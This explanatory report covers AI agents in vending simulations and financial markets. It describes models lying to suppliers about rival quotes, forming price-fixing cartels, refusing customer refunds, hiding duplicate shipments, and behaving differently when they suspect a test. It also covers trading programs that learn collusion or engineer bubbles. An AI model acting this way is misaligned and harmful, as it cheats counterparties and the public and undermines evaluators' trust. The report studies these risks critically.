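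Honest suppliers did better with Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.7 because it paid them higher prices and didn't lie to them. Fraudsters also did better, at the expense of the firm that owned the machine. Customers may have done worse, since they found empty slots and expensive Coke. Counting only lies would show an improvement but leave out the fraud and the empty slots.

Opus 4.8 may have done badly at business because of how much it reasoned, rather than because it was honest. When Andon Labs ran the test again with less reasoning, Opus 4.8 did much better. At the maximum setting, it had written about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. This filled its context window sooner, so it had to compress its history into summaries more than twice as often. Andon hypothesizes that it lost track of things as a result. An agent that forgets what it last paid will bargain badly whether or not it is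 honest. Even at the lower setting, Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7, so forgetting may not explain the whole gap.

Opus 4.8's written reasoning also suggests that it may have behaved better to avoid punishment. When it turned down collusion, it mostly cited the danger of being punished, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. This is a risk for suppliers and customers because an agent that behaves well out of caution may stop doing so when it expects nobody to check.

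### Fable 5 lied and still lost

Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that deception had returned. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices.

Fable 5 played five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also wrote about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice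 as high.

Fable 5 recognised what it was doing. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation," but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Asking a model whether price-fixing is wrong therefore wouldn't reveal whether it would fix prices. Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon speculates that the model may avoid the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the most harmful, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

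Even so, Fable 5 finished last of the three in the Arena, and when it worked alone it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort.

### Opus 5 did not win the Arena

Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 when running a simulated vending machine alone, according to Andon Labs. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) wrongly presented this figure, rounded to $11,182, as the result of a contest in which Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Vending Times called it the highest average balance. GPT-5.6 Sol won the contest, called the Arena, as the TechRepublic article also mentions.

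The mistake matters because it makes it seem that the most ruthless agent won. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 made up rival quotes, proposed or joined price-fixing schemes, and broke 11 truces with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Over six Arena games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. Matching GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds would have cost Opus 5 about $108 more per game, or roughly 1% of what it averaged when running alone. Some claims may have been invalid, and the two agents may have received different numbers of them, but refusing refunds evidently added little to profit. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

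The price agreements could have had a much larger effect. Suppose three sellers agree to charge $3 for a bottle of water that costs them $1, and a hundred customers divide evenly among them. Each seller makes a profit of about $67. If one then drops its price to $2.80 and attracts all hundred customers, it makes $180 and the others make nothing. When customers nearly always pick the cheapest option, a seller often makes the most by staying out of a price agreement that the others keep. GPT-5.5 may have profited this way from agreements it refused to join.

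Breaking a price truce also hurts rivals but helps customers. In the example, the two machines that kept to the agreed price lose all their sales, while every customer saves 20 cents. Opus 5 may have cheated other agents but helped the public when it broke truces, and the truces it kept would have helped other agents at the public's expense. The number of broken promises is therefore a poor measure of the total harm.

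### Newer models

Operating alone, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, the highest score on Andon Labs' leaderboard when the model was new. Andon Labs found that Astra never lied, but that the next three models it reported on, in September 2026, all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. In four Arena games among the three, GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, while Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930.

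Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. If the competitor would otherwise have matched the true price, the lie cost the competitor 35 cents per soda, or 26% of the revenue.

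Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 to match a price of $2.45, then told another supplier that the first was already charging $2.45. It also adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. A supplier that mistakenly sends a second shipment and is never told loses the full value of the goods, which can be far more than it would lose to a false quote.

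None of the three models took part in a cartel. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 still refused refunds to customers, as Grok 4.7 did in most cases. A model can therefore behave better toward rivals while continuing to cheat suppliers and customers.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Andon Labs tested in November 2026, ranked 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese article on Andon's findings. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it, including that each product has a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a set-up when a supplier closed down, and it treated customer complaints as test questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly correct,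 since the test does include dishonest suppliers, but they didn't help it run the business.

### Whether profit and deception rise together

If lying were part of being good at business, the agents that earned the most should be the ones that lied. The table compares models on the solo test, where they all face the same task. When GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were outside the top ten, and tenth place was $7,343.

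| Model | Average balance alone | Did Andon Labs report lies to suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | below $7,343 | No |
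| Claude Fable 5 | below $7,343 | Yes |

There is no clear relationship between deception and profit. Among the models with exact scores, the six that lied averaged $10,723 and the three that didn't averaged $10,886. Small differences in the ranking mean little. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon gives margins of $2,094 and $1,181 for their scores.

GPT-5.5 was honest with suppliers, stayed out of cartels and won in the Arena against models that lied and colluded, so an agent can evidently compete without deception. Removing deception from Opus 4.8 had mixed results for the people it dealt with. Honest suppliers benefited, but Opus 4.8 continued to fix prices, and its poor judgement enriched fraudsters. Fable 5 lied and colluded but still earned less than GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

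These comparisons can't establish how much a particular agent earns by lying, because the models differ in memory, bargaining and pricing as well as honesty. Any of those other differences could outweigh the gains from deception. A lie can be profitable in a single deal, as when a supplier matched a fake soda price. Measuring the overall effect would require running the same model with and without a rule against lying, then comparing its balance and its suppliers' earnings across the runs.

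A more skilled agent may be no more inclined to lie, but its lies can still cost others more. An agent that keeps its machine full buys more stock, so each false quote applies to more goods. A lie that costs the supplier 35 cents a can costs it $70 on an order of 200 cans and $700 on an order of 2,000.

Suppliers can also lose money to an agent that never lies. Andon Labs finds that the best performers tend to get low prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Some of the savings only offset overcharging by the test's dishonest wholesalers. The rest may reduce an honest supplier's profit, as in the office market, where a stronger agent got a better price at the other side's expense.

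### Objections to the test

The prompt may encourage ruthlessness because it makes money the sole measure of success. The Arena version also threatens underperforming agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (a system card is the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). Few employers would give a human buyer such an instruction, and a buyer who received one might cut corners too.

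The objection explains some of the misconduct but not the differences between models, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 competed under the same pressure as Fable 5 without lying to suppliers. Still, the prompt makes the results a poor guide to how often these agents would lie under ordinary instructions. TechRepublic suggests that businesses explicitly forbid price coordination and false claims to counterparties. It cites another experiment, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. A vending agent might respond similarly, and a firm could test this by adding one line to the prompt.

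Models also often suspect that they are in a simulation, where deceiving a supplier harms nobody. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customer was part of the simulation. The test may therefore measure how a model plays a game, and the same model might treat real people better.

Models that suspect they are in a simulation don't always behave worse. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it thought the simulation might punish it, so its good conduct may be as artificial as Fable 5's bad conduct. Fable 5.2 doubted whether the parties it dealt with were genuine, and an agent with the same doubts in an actual business could cheat real people it believed to be imaginary. Because of test awareness, agents in real businesses may lie more or less often than they did in the simulation.

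Anthropic's own audits rated Opus 5 low on deception, which also seems to contradict Andon's findings. But those audits cover many kinds of situation, and a model could be honest in most of them and still lie when it has a year to maximise a bank balance. Anthropic has also taken Andon's work seriously. Latent Space's *Reality* notes that Andon was the only outside evaluator with its own section in the Mythos Preview system card.

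Test awareness can also skew the audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined its models' internal workings during audits for signs that they believed they were being tested. That belief was linked to a concrete choice the model made in 32% of the transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% of those for Mythos 5.2. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether test awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse. If Opus 5 was more careful when it suspected an audit, its low rating would overstate how honestly it treats a supplier in ordinary business.

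## Trading programs that learn to collude

The vending agents arranged their cartels by email, so Andon Labs could read who had proposed what, but trading programs can keep each other's profits up without exchanging messages. Algorithmic collusion means pricing or trading programs keeping profits above the competitive level, with or without an explicit agreement. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports such collusion in a simulated financial market where the programs could not communicate and learned only from their own profits and losses. The traders on the other side lost more than they would have to competing programs.

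### A market with four kinds of trader

In each round, the participants trade an asset that expires at the end of the round. Informed speculators (two in the main simulations) know what the asset will be worth when it expires. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Information-insensitive investors, who might be pension funds or people trading on chart patterns, know only what the asset is usually worth, and they sell more the further the price rises above that. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed which, and sets the price. It tries to keep the price close to the true value and avoid holding much of the asset.

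The resulting price is

*p* = *v̄* + *λy*

where *v̄* is the asset's usual value, *y* is the net amount that speculators and noise traders want to buy, and *λ* is how far each unit moves the price. When there are many information-insensitive investors, they readily take the other side and the price depends mostly on how much they will absorb. When there are few, the market maker treats the orders mainly as clues and sets the price near its best guess of the true value.

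Suppose an asset usually worth $100 will turn out to be worth $106, and every 100 shares bought raise the price by $1. These numbers are invented, but the orders follow from the paper's equations for two speculators, without noise traders.

| | Both compete | Perfect cartel | One breaks ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares each speculator buys | 200 | 150 | 225 and 150 |
| Price | $104.00 | $103.00 | $103.75 |
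| Each speculator's profit | $400 | $450 | $506.25 and $337.50 |
| Loss to the people selling | $800 | $900 | $843.75 |

Each speculator's purchases raise the price for both. A competing speculator ignores what this costs the other, so it buys more than a cartel would allow. Either cartel member could make another $56.25 by raising its order to 225 shares, but this would cost its partner $112.50. To last, a cartel needs something that stops its members from doing this.

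### Learning by trial and error

The speculators are programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table that rates every order it could place in every situation it can distinguish. A situation consists of the previous round's price, the previous round's true value and the current true value. With 31 price levels, 10 values and 15 order sizes, the table holds 46,500 ratings. After each round, the program updates one of them:

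new rating = (1 − *α*) × old rating + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best rating in the next situation)

The weight on new experience, *α*, is 0.01 in the main simulations. If an order's rating in the table is 1,000 and the latest trial gives an estimate of 1,200, the rating rises to 1,002. The discount factor *ρ*, set at 0.95, determines how much future profits count. The program usually places the order with the highest rating. It sometimes places a random one to find out what happens, but does so less often as the simulation goes on.

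Learning this way is slow. Dou and colleagues ran each simulation until no speculator's strategy had changed for a million rounds, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second, that is between eight months and almost 1,600 years, in a market whose odds never change. Real markets change much faster, and few firms would accept the losses from so many mistakes. Dou and colleagues respond that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them. This avoids the losses, but programs that two firms train separately will not have traded against each other, and they may not respond to each other as programs that learned together do.

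### Collusion by punishment

The programs learned to punish each other when noise traders' orders were small and there were many information-insensitive investors. Under those conditions, the price is a good guide to how much the speculators traded.

At first both programs place mostly random orders, and large orders do well against a random opponent. As random orders become rarer, both programs trade heavily, the price moves most of the way to the true value, and the ratings of large orders fall. Eventually small orders have the higher rating after a moderate price move. Once both programs trade lightly after such a move, the next move is moderate too, so the situation recurs and the good profits raise the ratings of small orders further. After a big price move, large orders still have the highest rating. If one program trades too heavily and causes a big price move, both programs therefore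 trade heavily in the next round, and its profit falls. This has the same effect as a threat of punishment, although neither program has any concept of punishment or of a rival.

Dou and colleagues checked this by forcing one speculator to place a larger order for a single round. That speculator gained and the other lost. In the next round, both traded heavily and earned less than usual. In a separate test, they moved the price with an unexpected order from the noise traders. The programs didn't react to a tiny move, and they reacted with about the same strength to all larger moves. In the most convincing test, the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' tables, and the excess profit disappeared.

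With low noise, each speculator earned about 10% more than under competition. A perfect cartel of two would have earned 12.5% more, as in the example, so the programs achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain.

This kind of collusion fails when noise traders place large orders, because a big price move is then weak evidence of what the other speculator did. It also fails when information-insensitive investors are scarce. The market maker then watches orders so closely for clues that speculators have to trade lightly anyway to protect their information, and the price mostly reflects noise.

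### Collusion through shared caution

In those markets the programs still earned more than competitors would, because they had learned to trade too cautiously. Suppose a program places a large buy order and noise traders happen to buy heavily in the same round. The price jumps, the program loses a lot of money, and its rating of that order drops sharply. The program then avoids the order, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the low rating. If noise traders happen to sell instead, the program makes a large profit and rates the order too highly, but it keeps placing the order and later results soon correct the rating. Large orders are the most exposed to noise, so the programs are most likely to abandon them.

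If only one speculator made this mistake, the other would benefit, but when both make it, they trade less, as a cartel would, and both benefit. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence". When they forced one program to place a larger order in a noisy market, it made more money, but in the next round it went back to its usual order and the other program didn't react. Under the definition in earlier research on pricing programs, this may not count as collusion, since nothing deters either program from trading more, but the people trading against them lose money either way.

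Profits were highest, relative to competition, when noise was either very low or very high. In between, neither mechanism worked as well.

### Who pays

The table shows average gains and losses per round in three simulations with many information-insensitive investors. Market makers roughly broke even in all of them.

| Noise | Each of the two speculators | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
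|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| High | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Extreme | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

These are total losses, and most of them would occur without collusion, because the speculators know more than everyone else. If profits of 54 each are 10% above the competitive level, two competing speculators would have taken about 98 in total in the low-noise market, so collusion accounts for about 10 of the 108.

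Collusion probably didn't cause the noise traders' losses. Their own orders move the price against them, which by the price equation costs them 20 with high noise and 125 with extreme noise, exactly the amounts they lost. They would have lost the same amounts to competing speculators. The information-insensitive investors therefore bear the extra cost of collusion, even with extreme noise, where they make money overall but would have made more under competition.

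Collusion by either route also made prices less accurate. In the example, the price is $2 below the true value when the speculators compete and $3 below it when they form a cartel. The extra dollar of error would mislead people who rely on the price without trading the asset, such as lenders valuing collateral. Collusion also reduced liquidity, meaning that the market maker had to take more of the asset onto its own books when noise traders placed larger orders.

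Real markets usually have more than two speculators. When Dou and colleagues raised the number to nine, the programs captured less of the gap between competition and a perfect cartel, at least after the first few additions. But the gap itself grows with the number of speculators, so a smaller degree of collusion can do more harm. In the example, nine competing speculators would make a total of $324, while a cartel would still make $900. If nine programs captured only a fifth of that gap, the sellers would lose an extra $115, more than the extra $100 they lose to a perfect cartel of two.

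The number of speculators is also fixed within each simulation, so newcomers can't enter when profits are high. In the example, a third speculator that knew the true value could buy 150 shares while the cartel held back, pushing the price up to $104.50 and making $225. This would undermine the cartel, although a newcomer would need the same private information and might learn to hold back too.

### Better learners in quiet and noisy markets

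If shared caution comes from a learning error, a program that makes better decisions should err this way less often. In a noisy market, it would learn that larger orders are more profitable. According to the paper's theory, even perfectly rational speculators can't sustain the punishment strategy in such a market, so two better learners should end up competing, and the information-insensitive investors would lose less. Even one better learner would help those investors, at its rival's expense. In the example, the sellers' loss falls from $900 to $843.75 when one speculator abandons the shared caution.

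In a quiet market, better learning should have the opposite effect, because the punishment strategy depends on recognising patterns in past prices. Dou and colleagues tested part of this by giving the programs longer price histories or data on past orders, which strengthened the punishment strategy and raised profits. More patient programs, with a higher *ρ*, also colluded more in quiet markets, but patience made little difference in noisy ones.

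The experiments varied how quickly the programs learned and how long they experimented, and the programs earned excess profits across a broad range of settings. But every program used Q-learning, and the paper leaves more advanced methods to future work. It did not test whether a much more capable kind of learner would still be too cautious in a noisy market. The paper warns that limiting the programs' memory or complexity, which might prevent punishment, could make the excessive caution worse.

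### Programs that plan a bubble

The same three economists have since studied programs that plan ahead, and in this work more capable programs clearly do more damage. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) calls the original programs reactive because they only respond to past results. The newer ones also anticipate how their trades will change the market later.

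The informed speculators profit at the expense of positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $105. The speculators buy together and push the price to $108. The feedback investors then buy, which raises the price to $110, and the speculators sell to them as it rises. When the price falls back to $105, anyone who bought at $110 has lost $5 a share. Goldstein describes this sequence, though the prices here are invented. The speculators can also do the reverse after bad news, driving the price too low and buying the asset back.

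Coordinating to create and exploit a bubble is harder than coordinating to trade lightly. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles. Once a large bubble exists, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. If no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing whoever failed to help. The planning programs overcame both problems with a more elaborate version of the price-based punishment strategy, again without communicating. When there was a lot of feedback trading, they settled on creating and exploiting bubbles, and prices became more volatile. Reactive programs did not produce this pattern.

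The planning programs also cause a different kind of harm. Programs that collude by trading lightly leave the price too close to its usual level, while the planning programs push it past the true value, so people who would otherwise have bought at a fair price lose money. This result depends on enough investors chasing prices, and on the arbitrageurs who would normally trade against a bubble having limited means to do so.

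A trading program could also use a language model to mislead such investors. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a program that controlled a language model's posts on a simulated social network. The program learned to manipulate a trader that followed sentiment on the network, and increased its own profit by about 50%.

### Three programs with different goals

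In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (October 2026), Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues studied manipulation by giving trading programs different rewards. They rewarded an arbitrageur for steady returns, a manipulator for frequent trading, and a herd-follower for buying what had recently gone up. They trained the programs on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies and counted the hours in which each program's own strategy lost more than 2%. The herd-follower's losses of this size were the most frequent but brief, while the manipulator's were the least frequent but lasted longest. The arbitrageur had the steadiest risk-adjusted returns, except on two currencies where one version of it stopped trading.

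These results provide little evidence about counterparties, because each program traded alone and its orders had no effect on prices. The manipulator therefore had no influence on other traders, and the losses were the programs' own. The pilot also used only one training run per set-up, and the researchers judged how long the losses lasted by looking at charts.

In November, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) put the traders together in a mathematical model where orders do move prices. Traders seeking profit could gain by trading in the same direction as the herd, just ahead of it, but never by betting against it. In one simulation, this lengthened the average run of falling prices from 2.6 periods to 3.6. Unlike the planning programs, these traders needed no strategy for punishing each other, because the herd's predictable orders made following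 the trend profitable for each of them. Market makers who earned a fee for taking the other side shortened the runs, but they withdrew abruptly when too many traders joined the herd.

### Programs that set prices

The market maker in the simulation by Dou and colleagues roughly breaks even, but dealers could also use learning programs and keep their own prices uncompetitive. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, described an experiment with such dealers in a session recorded in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). The programs tended to stop learning before they reached the most competitive price, and the researchers found the programs' behaviour hard to predict or explain. When dealers' prices are uncompetitive, everyone who trades with them gets a worse price, whether or not they know anything about the asset.

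Language models weaken the objection that learning to collude takes long training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that a firm can give a language model pricing instructions in ordinary English and use it without first training it for a particular market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that language models' training data includes textbooks on how small groups of sellers behave, so a model may already have learned that price wars hurt all sellers. That paper also cites earlier experiments in which language-model agents kept prices above the competitive level under various prompts, possibly after less time than trial-and-error programs need.

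Those findings may not carry over to agents that differ. Collusion without an agreement requires sellers patient enough to give up a quick gain, and one impatient seller can spoil it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* examines such differences using agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1. Competing firms will often have agents with different instructions and data, which should make collusion harder than between identical copies. That protection is weaker if many firms buy the same agent.

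Sellers can also learn to collude with the platforms they sell on, without any agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which online platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that exploited the biases of shopping agents and reinforced each other, and consumers lost money.

### Why laws against agreements fit badly

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, covers collusion that suppresses competition in financial markets. Enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent. This approach suits people, who generally find it hard to sustain a cartel without talking to each other, but it works badly for programs that learn to compete less aggressively by observing only prices. An investigator would find no messages, and the two firms might each have told a program to maximise profit without knowing anything about the other's program.

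Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, because colluding means having a secret agreement and the researchers say there was none. The objection has some force in law, where a firm should be able to know what it must not do, but it doesn't affect the measured losses. The programs also held back more than traders ordinarily do to avoid moving the price. The competitive benchmark already includes that ordinary restraint, which is why competing speculators in the example stop at 200 shares each.

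A rule could instead target results, such as profits above the competitive level. Researchers can calculate that level in a simulation, but a regulator would have to estimate it in a real market without knowing what each trader knew. Goldstein notes that data on which traders use which algorithms is not available. He argues that experiments on programs are more reliable than experiments on people, because programs cannot detect whether they are in a laboratory. That is true of a table of ratings, but the vending agents, which ran on language models, often inferred that they might be in a test. Even a program that behaves the same way in both settings will face different rivals and odds in a real market.

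Regulators could still use the researchers' method to test a trading program before a firm deploys it. They could force a rival program to trade more heavily for one round and watch for retaliation. This would catch a program that had learned to retaliate, if it reacted to the test rival as it would to a real one. The test would miss a program that was only too cautious, because excessive caution produces no retaliation. A regulator would also struggle to explain to a firm why trading too little had broken the law.

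## Many trading agents reacting alike

Trading agents that share models, data or triggers can all make the same move at once. This is called correlated behaviour, and it does not require the agents to collude or even detect one another. If they all sell, the price can fall much further than any one agent could push it, and people who have never dealt with an agent lose money.

In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity, the ease of selling without pushing the price down (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole, published its own assessment. It considered how agents at different institutions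 might respond to similar information, and concluded that harm could follow even if every agent worked as intended (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control groups of interacting agents, and that shared technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together.

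In a 2024 speech, before today's agents existed, Hall raised the possibility that AI models could damage financial stability. Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis* quotes his view that trading agents might make markets more efficient in good times but leave them "increasingly brittle and highly correlated".

### From a shared signal to a stranger's loss

Suppose several thousand agents run on the same model and read the same news service. The service reports an accounting problem at a company, and within a minute all the agents decide to sell its shares. Market makers can't tell whether the sellers know something they don't, so they lower the prices they offer or stop buying. The remaining sellers find few buyers, and the price falls further than the report justified.

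A retired couple who sell shares that afternoon to pay for a new roof get less for them. A fund that borrowed money against its shares may have to sell some to satisfy its lender, which pushes the price lower still. Stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level, may go through near the bottom. Someone who doesn't need to sell may lose nothing if the price recovers by evening, so the losses fall mainly on people who can't wait.

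The committee is also concerned about bank deposits. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bank keeps 15% of its deposits in cash and lends out the rest. It can cope if customers move 10% of their savings elsewhere in a week, but not if their agents find a better rate and move 40% in an afternoon. Although each agent has served its customer well, the bank must quickly borrow or sell assets, and local businesses may find it harder to get a loan. Business Quarter reports the same concern, that faster movements of deposits and investments would leave banks and regulators less time to respond.

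### A hundred agents and one signal

Suppose 100 agents each hold $1 million of the same stock, and each has a 10% chance of selling all of it on a given day. Together they sell $10 million on an average day, whether or not their decisions are linked. The table compares agents that decide independently with agents that all follow one signal. In the middle column, ten unrelated models each control ten agents.

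| | Independent agents | Ten models, ten agents each | One shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sale | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of selling $20 million or more | 0.2% | 26% | 10% |
| Chance of selling $50 million or more | almost zero | 0.16% | 10% |
| Chance of selling all $100 million | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Suppose also that buyers will take the first $20 million at the current price, and that each further $10 million lowers the price by 1%. Independent agents then almost never move the price. Agents that share a signal lower it by 8% one day in ten, and a bystander who has to sell $10,000 of shares at the bottom gets $9,200. With ten separate models, the price falls by 1% or more on about 7% of days, but an 8% fall is too unlikely to ever be seen. The average amount sold doesn't reflect these differences, because the first $20 million doesn't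 lower the price and all the harm comes from the rare days when sales are much larger.

### What earlier automation did

On May 6, 2010, an American fund manager used a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows an index of share prices. The program based its selling speed on recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the selling program sped up. Many other automated traders withdrew. Share prices fell by about 9% from the previous day's close and recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) puts the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion.

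Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. An investor whose stop-loss order had sold a share at half its earlier price did not meet that threshold, so the sale stood and the loss was permanent.

Knight Capital's error two years later affected the people it traded with differently. Knight, a large American broker, had put new software on only seven of the eight servers that handled certain orders. On August 1, 2012, old code on the eighth bought and sold continuously for about 45 minutes. Knight made some 4 million trades and lost more than $460 million. No other firm's programs made the same mistake, and many of the people who traded with Knight got unusually good prices, so its shareholders bore most of the loss.

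American regulators and exchanges responded to the 2010 crash with trading pauses for individual stocks. They later replaced these with Limit Up-Limit Down, a system that blocks trades outside a moving price band and halts a stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The Securities and Exchange Commission also made brokers check orders before sending them to an exchange, and later fined Knight $12 million for breaking that rule. Such checks can stop one firm's runaway program but are less useful against correlated behaviour, because each order in the example is an ordinary $1 million sale that no broker has a reason to block.

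### Autonomy, diversity and coupling

Gong's model links the design of financial agents to outcomes such as volatility and liquidity. One variable is the depth of autonomy, or how much an agent may do without a person. If half the principals in the example have to approve each sale, some will be away and others will refuse, so fewer orders will arrive together. Another variable is heterogeneity, or how much the agents' models and data differ, which increases when agents go from one shared signal to ten separate models.

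Execution coupling is how directly a decision turns into an order. Suppose new buyers willing to take $20 million at the current price arrive every ten minutes. If agents decide to sell $100 million and place all their orders at once, the price still falls by 8%, but it doesn't fall if a rule spreads the orders from that same decision evenly over an hour.

Gong's model also includes the concentration of infrastructure, since an outage at one provider could take many agents offline at once, including some that would have bought. The last variable is how much of the agents' activity supervisors can see.

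Gong argues that the risk to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them. The example fits this argument, since all 100 accounts would still share one model even if that model were smarter. But Gong's evidence is narrow. It covers how share prices moved after announcements of new agent capabilities, and Gong does not present it as a test of the whole theoretical model. The variables are therefore more useful as a list of what to examine than as a way to estimate the chance of a crash.

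### Fifteen published designs

Wang and Saxena examined the designs that builders of trading agents are likely to copy. They chose 15 of 127 candidate papers, each describing a trading system based on a language model in enough detail to assess. Twelve of the 15 report using a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. TradingAgents, the most popular design, now uses GPT-6 Sol by default. Programmers have bookmarked it more than 100,000 times on the code-sharing site GitHub. If many of them keep the default model, one software update could change the behavior of many agents on the same day.

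The researchers scored each design on whether it could foresee a crash, react quickly, limit its losses and recover. Of the 60 scores, 39 were zero and none was the maximum. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. TradingAgents, for example, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration, about as long as the steepest part of the 2010 crash. No paper describes a system that both records where a piece of news came from and looks for a second source before trading on it.

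A zero means only that the paper doesn't describe the safeguard, and a working system may still have it. Seven of the designs have published code, and none of that code enforces a stop-loss or a limit on position size outside the language model. The code can't place orders either, so anyone who wants to trade with it has to connect it to a broker and could add limits then. The scores also involve a good deal of judgement. A parallel assessment by a language model disagreed with the human one on 53% of items, and an audit of the seven code releases matched the scores from the papers in only 39 of 63 cases.

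### Four hundred agents and a fake headline

To test what could happen without these safeguards, Wang and Saxena gave shares to three models, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. All three sold all their shares after reading a single fake headline. They did the same after reading the fake press release that cut the market value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Filters that look for planted instructions would miss such news because it contains none.

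The researchers then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents made decisions the way the three models had. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold its whole holding in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. In Gong's terms, the agents had little diversity and very tight coupling between decision and execution.

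A second experiment, without false news, began with a crash the same size as the one in 2010 and added 400 agents running on a model that sells when prices fall. The agents deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. A bystander forced to sell at the bottom would have received $8,270 for shares worth $10,000 before the crash, $810 less than without the agents.

Limit Up-Limit Down did not pause trading in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. The crashes may have been too quick or too shallow to trigger it. Two other safeguards each removed both effects in the simulation, including across 15 variations of the set-up. One automatically froze an agent's orders without consulting the language model, and the other imposed hard loss limits outside the model.

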